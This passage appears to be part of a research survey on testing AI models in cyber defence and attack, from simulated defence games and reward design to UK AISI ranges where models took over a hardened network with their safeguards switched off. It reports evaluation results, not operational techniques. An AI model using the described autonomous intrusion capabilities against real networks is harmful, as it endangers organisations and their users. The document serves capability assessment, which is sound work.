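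These tests varied only the effectiveness values and assumed that the graph was complete. In the payment-terminal scenario, judges giving numerical scores consistently preferred Gemini's strategy, which prioritised point-to-point encryption. Encryption did not cover the paths in the graph especially well, but security experts widely recommend it against this threat. The judges departed from the formal task, though the graph may have left out a real benefit of encryption.

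The optimal defence also depends on the assumed attacker. If the probabilities in the formula are right, $r(x)$ is still an upper limit on how often an attacker that chooses a worse path will succeed, but a different set of controls might work better against that attacker. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) compared three sets of assumptions about the attacker on a graph of 33 nodes with several largely independent routes, and each led to a different optimal defence.

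In games that are not zero-sum, a wrong assumption can remove the guarantee. *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) studied a game in which the defender places decoys in a network. The usual Stackelberg solution assumes that an attacker with several equally good targets picks the one that suits the defender best. These ties are common because real networks contain many interchangeable machines. A defence designed for an attacker that sometimes makes mistakes did better in all 144 scenarios in which the defender had misjudged the attacker. Ties do no harm in Malacaria and Zhang's formula, because two paths with equal chances of success are equally bad for the defender.

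### Recommendations for using models in defence planning

Malacaria and Zhang recommend giving models an explicit attack graph, hiding who proposed each option, avoiding suggestive labels, and asking for categories or comparisons instead of numerical scores. They also suggest combining several models and checking the models' advice with a formal solver.

The evidence for removing labels is strong because the experiment changed only the label. The evidence on explicit graphs comes mainly from models acting as judges, so it does not show how much a graph would improve the defences that models choose themselves. Combining models evens out individual quirks but would not remove a shared bias, and all four judges sometimes preferred the poor strategy when it was labelled "optimal". A formal solver avoids these biases but still depends on the same uncertain numbers.

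### Training models on solved games

Another possible intervention is fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on examples of a task. *Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies* (Sayed, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses a zero-sum game on networks of 8 to 25 nodes. The defender places one honeypot, a decoy that reveals an intruder, on an edge of the attack graph, and the attacker chooses a path to a valuable machine. One machine then leaves the network, and the defender must choose new probabilities for placing the honeypot. The prompt lists the possible placements, the attack paths and the payoffs, and the model answers with a probability for each placement.

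A solver computed the equilibrium for 3,015 such cases. The researchers fine-tuned six small open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 1,047 of these cases and tested them on 1,524. They measured exploitability, which is how much more the defender loses against an ideal attacker than it would with equilibrium play. For scale, the average loss at equilibrium was about 364. The table shows exploitability before and after fine-tuning, and lower is better.

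| Model or strategy | All cases | Removed machine was on an attack path | Removed machine was on no attack path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 598 → 217 | 532 → 433 | 636 → 91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 588 → 257 | 508 → 480 | 634 → 128 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 590 → 330 | 517 → 512 | 633 → 224 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 604 → 355 | 482 → 510 | 675 → 266 |
| Neural-Chat 7B | 867 → 452 | 496 → 540 | 1,083 → 401 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 646 → 522 | 518 → 585 | 721 → 486 |
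| Equal odds for every placement | 480 | 451 | 497 |
| Solver | 9 | 7 | 11 |

Fine-tuning reduced overall exploitability by 19% to 64%. Five of the six fine-tuned models did better than a defender that chooses placements uniformly at random. None of the untuned models did, and neither did four inexpensive commercial models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored between 511 and 541.

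Almost all of the gain came from cases in which the removed machine was on no attack path. When the removal did affect the attacker's paths, three of the six models became worse after training, and only Mistral did better than chance. Sayed and colleagues argue that the models learned which removals matter, but the results are also consistent with memorisation. They split the cases at random, so most networks had cases in both the training and test sets. Removing a machine that is on no attack path changes neither the attacker's options nor the solution. A model could therefore have seen the same solution in training, for the removal of a different machine from the same network.

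The exploitability figures also reflect formatting errors as well as bad strategy. The researchers did not correct invalid answers, such as probabilities that failed to add up to 1, and included many of them in the averages. Mistral gave valid probabilities in 12% of cases before fine-tuning and 72% afterwards, so some of its improvement may come from learning the format. The researchers also trained for longer than the validation data suggested because this gave better results on the test cases, which may make the final figures somewhat optimistic.

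Sayed and colleagues trained the language models to replace a solver that becomes slow when a network keeps changing. At this size, the solver took 0.1 seconds per case and the models took between 1.3 and 20.5 seconds. They expect the models to be faster than the solver with more honeypots, since the number of possible placements grows quickly, but they tested only one honeypot. They also did not test the models on entirely new networks. Keeping every case from some networks out of the training data would show whether the gain carries over to them.

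## Defending simulated networks of 15 to 1,010 hosts

A defender responding to an intrusion has to make repeated decisions, with only alerts to show where the attacker might be, whereas one that buys its protections in advance decides once. Simulators let researchers test this kind of defense on networks of whatever size they choose. *Towards a High Fidelity Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents* (Oesch, Chaulagain and colleagues, 2024) introduced Cyberwheel, a simulator from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States that represents a network as a graph of hosts (machines) grouped into subnets.

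*Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah, October 2026) used Cyberwheel to compare language models with defenders trained by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The networks had 15, 100 and 1,010 hosts.

### The game in Cyberwheel

Each episode lasts 100 steps. A scripted attacker starts on a random host and works through six stages: ping sweep, port scan, discovery, lateral movement to another host, privilege escalation and impact, which disrupts a server.

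For each host, the defender sees current and past alerts, any defences in place and an estimate of the attack stage. It also sees totals for each subnet, but it never sees the attacker directly. At every step, it can place a decoy in a subnet, isolate a host from the network or do nothing.

Two controllers share these decisions. A planner picks a subnet every five steps, and an executor picks an action within that subnet at every step. Doppalapudi and colleagues tested three combinations: RL in both roles, a language model as planner with an RL executor, and a language model in both roles. They trained the RL controllers from scratch for each network but did not train the language models on the task.

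The reward for a step adds up the following amounts.

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Attacker completes a ping sweep, port scan or discovery | −1, −2 or −5 |
| Attacker completes lateral movement, privilege escalation or impact | −10, −20 or −50 |
| Attacker enters a decoy, or the defender blocks lateral movement | +15 |
| Defender catches the attacker | +10 |
| Defender protects a critical asset | +25 |
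| Defender isolates a host | −1, then −0.1 per step |
| Defender places a decoy | −0.1 per step |
| Defender isolates an uncompromised host | a further −10 |

The running penalties for decoys and isolations stop rising at 1.5 per step. The example below assumes that these penalties begin one step after the action and that entering a decoy earns only the 15-point bonus. It leaves out an adjustment for actions outside the attacker's subnet.

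| Step | Attacker | Defender | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completes a port scan | Places a decoy | −2 |
| 2 | Completes discovery | Isolates a healthy host | −5 − 1 − 10 − 0.1 = −16.1 |
| 3 | Moves into the decoy | Does nothing | 15 − 0.2 = 14.8 |

The total is −3.3. If the defender had done nothing in step 2, it would have been 7.8.

The weights also determine how certain a defender should be before it isolates a host. Suppose an alert is genuine with probability $p$, and isolating a compromised host blocks one lateral movement. Isolation then earns 15 and avoids a loss of 10 if the alert is genuine, and costs 10 if it is false. Including the action's cost of 1, it pays on average when

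$$25p - 10(1-p) - 1 > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > 0.31.$$

If the penalty for isolating a healthy host were 50 instead of 10, the threshold would be 0.68. A good defender would isolate far fewer hosts, even with the same network and attacker.

### Results at three sizes

The main measure is the impact rate, the percentage of steps in which the attacker completes its final stage. With RL in both roles, this rate rose from 1.22% at 15 hosts to 5.10% at 100 and 15.20% at 1,010. The table gives the rates for the language models, first as planner only and then in both roles.

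| Model | 15 hosts | 100 hosts | 1,010 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.25 / 4.45 | 5.15 / 5.75 | 9.10 / 14.10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.65 / 3.80 | 3.85 / 3.90 | 9.25 / 2.95 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B* | 0.25 / 0.15 | 2.70 / 3.20 | 8.40 / 0.85 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.50 / 0.60 | 2.25 / 0.25 | 9.25 / 0.10 |
| Trendyol-70B* | 13.65 / 0.05 | 2.40 / 2.80 | 10.85 / 11.60 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.45 / 0.10 | 3.20 / 0.05 | 9.25 / 0.00 |

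*Specialised in cybersecurity.

In both roles, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B kept impacts rare at every network size. Llama-3.3-70B also limited successful lateral movement to 1.00%–1.40% of steps, or little more than one per episode, while the rate for the RL pair rose from 5.32% to 17.95%. Parameter count alone doesn't explain these results, since Trendyol-70B went from almost no impacts at 15 hosts to 11.60% at 1,010.

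When language models replaced only the RL planner, five of the six did worse than it at 15 hosts, with Llama-3.3-70B raising the impact rate from 1.22% to 16.45%. At 1,010 hosts, all six did better than the RL planner, but none got the impact rate below 8.40%. The RL executor may have learned to depend on how its original planner chose subnets, in which case a better planner could still produce worse results.

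Doppalapudi and colleagues conclude that better planning brings limited gains unless execution also improves. However, on the largest network, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B had identical results as planners on every reported measure. All the runs used one random seed, and the executor always took its highest-rated action, so the three planners probably either chose the same subnets or chose different ones without affecting the executor. In either case, these runs provide little evidence about the value of planning. Testing an RL planner with a language model executor, which the researchers leave to future work, would help separate the effects of planning and execution.

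The results also leave out the total reward and the number of healthy hosts the defender isolated. The researchers report how often the attacker moved, caused an impact or failed, and a defender could score well on those measures by cutting off half the network. They did not test a defender that does nothing or one that follows a simple rule, such as placing a decoy at every step, which would never incur a penalty of more than 1.5 per step.

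Each combination played 20 episodes, so even if none had an impact, the true share of episodes with an impact could be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. The study used only one network of each size, so the results may be specific to those networks.

### Separating size from reward

Doppalapudi and colleagues kept the reward weights the same at all three sizes, so a change in weights did not cause the RL pair's decline. The two best language models' results also show that a defender can protect the largest network with the same observations and actions. But the RL controllers had to learn from the reward, and a reward that works well for training on a small network may work badly on a large one.

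*Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) varied both features. It trained RL defenders with five rewards on networks of 2 to 50 machines connected in a line, with 25 training runs for each condition. This table shows the average number of compromised machines for four of the rewards.

| Reward in each step of training | 2 machines | 10 machines | 50 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
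| +1 if none are compromised | 0.60 | 0.63 | 9.75 |
| +1 if none are compromised, −1 if all are | 0.92 | 0.85 | 6.58 |
| −1 for each compromised machine | 0.98 | 3.21 | 17.78 |
| −1 for each compromised machine, plus action costs | 0.85 | 4.03 | 16.06 |

The choice among these rewards mattered little with 2 machines but a lot with 50. When the attacker always moved first, the best possible average was 0.9. On the 50-machine network, all 25 runs with each of the first two rewards reached that average, while none with the last two did. A tester who had used only the more detailed rewards might have concluded that 50 machines were too many for RL.

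In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) kept the Cyberwheel network at 15 hosts and asked Claude Sonnet 4 to suggest reward weights for training RL defenders. The reward for placing a decoy was −20 under the original weights, 20 under one alternative and −5 under another. They then measured the minimum number of steps before the attacker's first impact, excluding the fastest 5% of episodes. Across nine combinations of weights, this minimum ranged from 10 to 18 steps.

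They recommend switching between defenders depending on whether the attacker is ordinary, stealthy or aggressive. But the attacker followed the same script in every experiment, and the labels refer only to how the defender's reward weighted its actions. The experiment therefore shows that these weights can affect a defender on a fixed network, but not which defender works best against a stealthy attacker. With 50 episodes per combination, the fastest 5% is only two or three episodes, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

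### Language models in the CAGE challenges

The best-known tests of automated network defence are the CAGE challenges, public competitions that use a simulator called CybORG. The first two involved a small company network, and the third involved a network of drones (*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, 2023). In the fourth, CAGE 4, five defenders each protect part of a larger network. Their shared score falls when simulated users cannot work or reach a service, or when the attacker causes an impact.

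Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, tested language models in CAGE 4. A team of five GPT-4o-mini agents scored an average of −2,547 against several attackers, compared with −493 for a team of RL agents. Against an attacker that concentrated on impacts, the language models did worse than no defenders at all. They also took about 104 times as long to run.

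The researchers ran only two episodes per setting, but the gap is too large to be due to chance alone. However, it may not reflect ability at network defence. The RL agents had trained on the score, but Castro and colleagues left it out of the language models' prompt to see how the models would reason in a realistic incident. The prompt also included a warning that restoring a host disrupts users, which may explain why a language model in a mixed team avoided this action. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2025, so the result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

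*What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) reports further problems with the score. Actions in CAGE 4 take several steps, and the simulator silently discards any order sent to a defender that is still busy. The team loses a point for every order to restore a host, even a discarded one. The challenge's reward tables don't list this penalty, yet it accounts for 40.3 of the 50.9 points between the two leading RL defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert.

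Castro and colleagues omitted the option to wait from their prompt, so their language models could keep giving orders while busy. A count of the actions the models chose may therefore overstate what the models did.

The attacker's priorities affect scores far more than the penalty for restoring a host does. When Rice and colleagues made the standard attacker move faster and concentrate on impacts, without changing the network, KEEP's average score fell from −187 to −1,116. Scores from papers that use different attackers are therefore not comparable, even if the papers all use CAGE 4.

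### Language models as attackers

Earlier studies mostly gave language models the attacker's role. *Out of the Cage* (Rigaki, Lukáš and colleagues, 2024) introduced NetSecGame, in which an attacker has to find particular data in a simulated network and send it to an outside server. The attacker loses 1 point per step, gains 100 for success and loses 50 if detected. The defender is a statistical rule rather than an agent, and it checks for repeated actions.

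Their best agent, based on GPT-4, played 30 games in each of four settings, with at most 60 steps per game.

| Network | Wins without a defender | Wins with a defender |
|---|---|---|
| Five servers and one client machine | 100% | 83% |
| Five servers and five client machines | 100% | 50% |

Without a defender, the four extra client machines had no apparent effect on the agent's win rate, but they made its attacks longer. Its average reward fell from 83.1 on the smaller network to 77.1 on the larger one, which means that it needed about 23 steps instead of 17. Longer attacks give a defender more chances to notice something, so the extra steps became a disadvantage once there was a defender. The prompt did not tell the agent to avoid detection. An RL attacker trained for 50,000 games won 71% of the time in the hardest setting.

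Rigaki and colleagues also used CyberBattleSim, a Microsoft simulator in which an attacker tries to take over a network. Their GPT-4 agent won all ten games on a chain of ten machines, but only after they told it, falsely, that the network had more than 20 machines. In initial tests, it had stopped searching before it found the last one.

*DefenderBench* (Zhang, Côté and colleagues, 2025) turns two CyberBattleSim networks into text games in which the model plays the attacker. Its defence tasks involve recognising malicious messages and websites and finding or fixing faults in code, so they do not test network defence. One network is a regular chain of 12 machines, and the other is less regular. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took over every machine in both. Llama 3.3 70B took over the whole chain but only a third of the other network, and GPT-4-turbo took over 90% of the chain and 47% of the other network.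 Agents that chose at random did about equally well on both, taking over 19% and 22%. Regular structure therefore seems to have helped some models, an effect that a count of machines would not capture.

### Randomising users, attacker and topology

If every episode uses the same network and attacker, a defender can do well by learning their quirks. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (September 2026), Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues varied three features at random before each episode: whether simulated users were present, whether the attacker took a direct route to its target or explored more widely, and whether some of three minor machines were missing.

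Their network had 37 real virtual machines in a cyber range run by the Swedish Defence Research Agency. The automated defenders were a simple rule and two RL agents, not language models. (*In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, by Gao, Hammar and Li (2026), tested a language model agent for incident response on logs of past incidents.) A defender could shut a machine down or block its traffic to other subnets. The table shows average total costs when users were present; lower is better.

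| Defender | Direct attacker | Exploring attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Rule that responds to every alert | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| RL | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| RL, trained with false and missed alerts | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| People | 2,956 | 2,875 |

Because the features varied randomly, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one from the same 134 episodes. The attacker's strategy had the largest effect. The automated defenders usually did worse when users were present, because the users' ordinary work set off false alerts and the defenders responded by shutting down healthy machines. Removing minor machines had no significant effect, but none of them was on the direct attacker's route, so this tested only a mild change in topology.

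Against the direct attacker, doing nothing led to a lower weighted total of damage and disruption than any automated defence. This result depends on the weights given to each. The best RL agent reduced damage from the attack from 2,883 to 1,655, but its own actions added 4,157 in disruption. Damage would have to count about 3.4 times as much for the agent to do better than no defence, or 1.25 times as much without users. The five human participants caused much less disruption, but their averages are uncertain because there were only two or three people per attacker.

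### What simulation buys and removes

Each of the 134 episodes in the Swedish range lasted two hours, after half an hour for the network to settle, so running them one after another would take 335 hours, or about two weeks. Simulation can be much faster. In CAGE 4, Castro and colleagues' team of RL agents finished an experiment in 45 seconds. Language models lose much of this speed because they take so long to choose actions, and GPT-4o-mini took 78 minutes to finish the same experiment. Simulation still lets a tester set the number of hosts exactly and repeat an episode with the same attacker and random events.

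Simulated networks leave out detail, which *The Road Towards Autonomous Cybersecurity Agents* (2023) warns can make it hard to transfer learned behaviour to real networks. According to *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* (2025), CybORG has too little user activity and makes attackers and defenders act in an unrealistic sequence. The order of moves can greatly affect results. In Bates and colleagues' 50-machine network, defenders trained with the reward that worked best overall averaged 0.9 compromised machines when the attacker always moved first, but 18 when the order varied.

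Simulators also leave out most of what can go wrong with real tools. In the Swedish range, reports arrived late and some of the defender's commands got lost in traffic. A Cyberwheel defender can isolate a host with one menu choice and never has to work out how to do it. The simulated attacker cannot tell a decoy from a real machine, but a real intruder might notice the difference and avoid the decoy.

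A fixed menu also prevents a language model from taking actions that the designers did not foresee, such as containing an intrusion in an unusual way or breaking the network by mistake. A low impact rate in Cyberwheel is therefore evidence that a model can choose well among three defensive actions. Testing whether it can carry them out requires giving it real tools on a realistic network.

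## The UK AI Security Institute's timed tasks and cyber ranges

UK AISI gives its agents working tools and full operating systems instead of a short list of actions. Its tests have three levels. The first consists of short, self-contained tasks, graded by how long they take a human expert. The second consists of simulated company networks in which an agent has to complete a long chain of linked steps. The third is Zero Energy, a hardened network whose designers did not deliberately add a way in. No model had finished any of the networks before April 2026, but by December two models were solving the hardest one every time.

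### Flag tasks at four levels

UK AISI began in 2023 by questioning models in chat, then added capture-the-flag tasks and later cyber ranges as models improved. It sorts the capture-the-flag tasks into four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on expert tasks 73% of the time.

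Recent models also get a larger token budget on the harder levels, with up to 2.5 million tokens on the two lower levels and 50 million on the two upper ones. If a model does worse on practitioner tasks than on apprentice tasks despite a budget 20 times as large, the drop probably understates the effect of difficulty.

The machines in a flag task can usually all reach each other, as Ghanem points out, and there are few false leads, so an agent has little need to explore or backtrack. The result is also a yes or no, unless the tester adds checkpoints or reads the logs to see how far the agent got.

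### How a time horizon is estimated

Labels such as "practitioner" and "expert" rank tasks by difficulty but don't show how much harder one is than another. A time horizon is instead based on how long a human expert needs to complete a task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes how the institute applies this idea to its "narrow cyber suite", a collection of self-contained tasks that test skills such as reverse engineering.

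Testers first assign each task the time a human expert needs to complete it. UK AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. The agent then attempts all the tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens on each. Finally, the testers fit a curve relating the agent's success rate to these times and find the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen threshold, here 80%.

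A common choice is a logistic curve, which *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* also uses. If $t$ is the human time for a task, it can be written as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $h$ is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the probability to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

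$$t_{80} = \frac{h}{4^{1/\beta}}.$$

Here is an invented example with two agents, both with $\beta = 1$.

| Human expert time | Agent A (invented) | Agent B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 89% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 67% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 33% |

Agent A has an 80% horizon of one hour. Agent B reaches 50% at eight hours, so its 80% horizon is two hours. If B came out five months after A, the horizon would have doubled in that time. B's average score across the four lengths is only about 10 percentage points higher than A's, so a doubled horizon can show up as only a small rise in an ordinary pass rate.

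UK AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes. The estimate applies only to tasks similar to those in the suite and to the institute's setup, including the token limit.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, and an agent may take much more or less time. Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 finished one reverse-engineering task in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, where UK AISI thought an expert could need about 12 hours. Human time is also an imperfect measure of how difficult a task is for a model. UK AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, and easily complete others that people find hard. Two tasks of the same length can therefore have very different success rates, which weakens the fit of the curve.

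### From eight months to 4.7

To estimate a trend, UK AISI takes the most capable models at each date and fits an exponential curve to their horizons:

$$H(m) = H_0 \times 2^{m/D},$$

where $H_0$ is the horizon at the start, $m$ is the number of months since then and $D$ is the doubling time. In November 2025, the institute put $D$ at 8 months. In February 2026, it revised the figure to 4.7 months, counting from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. The difference builds up quickly. With a doubling time of 8 months, a 16-minute horizon grows to about 45 minutes in a year, and with 4.7 months it grows to about 94.

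The November estimate was the same at the 50% and 80% thresholds. That would follow if the steepness of the curve, $\beta$, stayed about the same from model to model, since the ratio between the two horizons depends only on $\beta$.

The February figure does not depend heavily on any one model, since leaving out any single model gave a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. UK AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons on software tasks. This supports the February figure because METR uses different tasks, although software and cyber skills overlap and some of the models are the same.

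Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. In May 2026, UK AISI said it was unclear whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

### Why the suite ran out of hard tasks

The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Under the usual token limit, Claude Mythos Preview passed all six in every attempt. GPT-5.5 passed five of them in every attempt, and without the limit it also passed the sixth every time.

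Such scores provide almost no information for fitting the curve. Suppose, in another invented example, that an agent passes 97% of attempts at 10-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about 81 hours with $\beta = 1$, but about 28 hours with $\beta = 2$. Only longer tasks could help determine which value of $\beta$ is right, and the suite has none. UK AISI's error ranges for the two models therefore have very high upper ends.

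The suite also has only six long tasks. Even if these were a random sample of all similar long tasks, an agent that passed all six could still fail up to 39% of the others, at the 95% confidence level. Humans made few timed attempts at these six, so their estimated lengths are among the less certain in the suite.

The token limit keeps the method usable for longer. Without it, according to UK AISI, success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon. The limit also gives old and new models the same budget, which makes the trend easier to interpret. But it holds back recent models more, because they make better use of extra tokens, so the gap between old and new models is probably wider at large budgets and the doubling time might be shorter.

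### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small company network in 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. UK AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. The institute's other early range, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. In both ranges, the agent starts with access to the network and can find a route that the designers planted.

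| Model | Reported | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not solved |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | – |

A checkpoint is a saved version of a model from some point in its training. UK AISI concluded that capability can jump without a new model release. The results on The Last Ones are too few to establish this by themselves. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, two sets of ten runs would still differ by three or more successes about 26% of the time. The first full solutions of Cooling Tower strengthen the case.

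On The Last Ones, UK AISI also counted completed steps. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16, against 22 for the first version of Mythos Preview.

The institute plots these averages against the number of tokens used, up to 100 million, which is 40 times the limit in the timed suite. This makes the token budget another axis of complexity. Models kept completing more steps as the budget grew, and the institute expected Mythos Preview to improve further beyond 100 million. Models are harder to compare at the largest budgets because the institute ran some older models less often at 100 million tokens and stopped others, such as GPT-4o, at 10 million.

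Neither range had active defenders, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alerts. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. The institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

### Zero Energy

UK AISI built a series of harder ranges after April, and Zero Energy is the hardest. It represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the American security company SpecterOps helped build it and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber security, helped review its security design. The corporate, management and research systems each have their own Windows domain structure. The protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic,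 a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated security software on the machines.

The agent receives only a goal, administrative control of the research systems, and a connection to the network. It has no login details.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
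| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of infrastructure problems, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). That is the agent's own running time, so it isn't comparable with the human times used to calculate a time horizon.

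GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs on this network, which puts its true success rate above about 78% at the 95% confidence level. Success rates no longer distinguish the two Astra models, but GPT-6.2 Astra took less than half as long as the other and cost less than half as much.

Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and models solved it the first time the institute used it. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The institute also saw models carry out original research on the range's systems, forming and testing hypotheses and building their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in its earlier ranges.

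Several conditions made the test easier than an attack on a similar real company:

- UK AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.
- Nobody, human or AI, was watching the network or responding to alerts.
- A configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the designers intended.
- One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it worked badly with the range's virtual machines.
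- The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

The network was small and had no cloud services, no real users and none of the neglected old systems that most companies accumulate. Old systems and careless users would usually give an attacker more openings. Cloud services might be harder or easier to attack, and would require different skills. UK AISI thinks a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results, and calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for this range, but because of the missing defenders and the unintended access, the findings aren't a lower limit on how the models would do against real companies.

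The result also bears on OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. A model meets this threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Constantin reports that UK AISI considers its results consistent with OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the threshold. Zero Energy is mainly evidence for the second condition, because one simulated network provides little evidence about many real-world systems.

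### CyScenarioBench's tasks, paths and campaigns

Irregular, the company that worked with UK AISI on token budgets, has its own private benchmark with three nested levels, described in *CyScenarioBench*. The benchmark organises these levels with attack trees, which are branching diagrams of the ways to reach a goal and the conditions each step requires.

| Level | What the model faces | What it measures | Main weakness |
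|---|---|---|---|
| Task | A single skill | Basic competence | No need to sequence steps or adapt |
| Path | Several steps along one branch of the tree | Planning and decisions over a long run | Covers only part of an operation |
| Campaign | A full simulated attack with several possible paths, obstacles and uncertainty | Competence from start to finish, including recovery from errors | Hard to design, and more exposed to contamination |

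UK AISI's flag tasks correspond to the task level. The Last Ones is as long as a campaign, but its planted route makes it somewhat like a path. Zero Energy is closest to a campaign.

Good results on tasks may not carry over to paths, because failures compound across steps. An agent that has to complete 32 steps in a row, with one try at each, finishes about 52% of runs if it succeeds at each step 98% of the time, but only about 14% if it succeeds 94% of the time. Real agents may do far better than this because they can notice a mistake and try again. Separate tasks can't measure how well they recover, and Irregular records failures of this kind, such as taking a wrong branch or continuing down a dead end.

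Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which uses a different set of tests called FrontierCyber, shows that task scores can miss a large difference between models. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on single tasks in simulated network attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94%. On tasks in finding and exploiting software flaws, they scored 100% and 85%. Yet on Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

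In the same assessment, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. This weakness may not have hindered the models much in Zero Energy, because nobody was watching. Irregular also reported that GPT-6 Astra's successes did not extend to "fully hardened targets". This does not necessarily contradict the Zero Energy results, because the two organisations used different targets and "hardened" does not refer to a fixed level of difficulty.

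CyScenarioBench nests steps within paths, so if a model fails a path, a tester can give it the path's steps one at a time. If the model succeeds at every step, that suggests the difficulty lies in combining them. UK AISI's flag tasks are self-contained exercises, so testers can't use them to run the same check on its ranges.

Irregular builds its scenarios from studies of real incidents, with new network layouts that it keeps private. Some include simulated employees who differ in how alert they are to deception. The secrecy reduces contamination but prevents outsiders from checking whether a campaign is harder than a path. Irregular acknowledges that the environments are artificial and that its measures of how errors build up over long runs are coarse.

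### What stopped GPT-5.6 Sol?

UK AISI's graded tests rank models clearly, but when a model fails at a harder level, the result doesn't show why, because levels such as The Last Ones and Zero Energy differ in several ways at once.

| Feature | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Route to the goal | Planted | None planted |
| Security controls | Weak | Strong, with automated protection |
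| Intended starting point | Inside the network | Outside the internal systems, without login details |
| Goal | Takeover of the whole network | Control of the research systems |

GPT-5.6 Sol might have failed on Zero Energy because it could not find a route that nobody had planted, could not get past the protections, or lost track during a long run. Each explanation leads to a different forecast. The model could still be dangerous to a well-protected company that had made one serious mistake if the lack of a planted route stopped it, but the same company might be fairly safe if the protections did.

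Cooling Tower shows that a range's label can be misleading. The first version of Mythos Preview failed on it, but UK AISI found that the model had got stuck in the part of the range that consists of ordinary office systems. The failure is therefore almost no evidence about the model's ability to attack industrial equipment, the feature that sets Cooling Tower apart.

Testing the same models on two ranges would at least compare the ranges' overall difficulty. UK AISI did this in another exercise in 2026, with seven models and 122 runs. That exercise led to an incident in which the agents' internet access was central. Isolating the effect of one feature requires versions of the same range that differ only in that feature. A tester could add a route to Zero Energy, change nothing else and run GPT-5.6 Sol again. If the model then succeeded, the missing route had stopped it before. Correcting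 the configuration mistake and rerunning the Astra models would likewise show how much the extra access had helped.

Such versions should cost much less than a new range, but producing them automatically is difficult. Ghanem explains that programs that generate ranges tend to combine ready-made weaknesses and are poor at creating clues that make sense across a whole network, such as a document on one machine that describes another. GENSTRAT can discard thousands of poor card games and keep 50 good ones, but this isn't possible with networks that take months to build.

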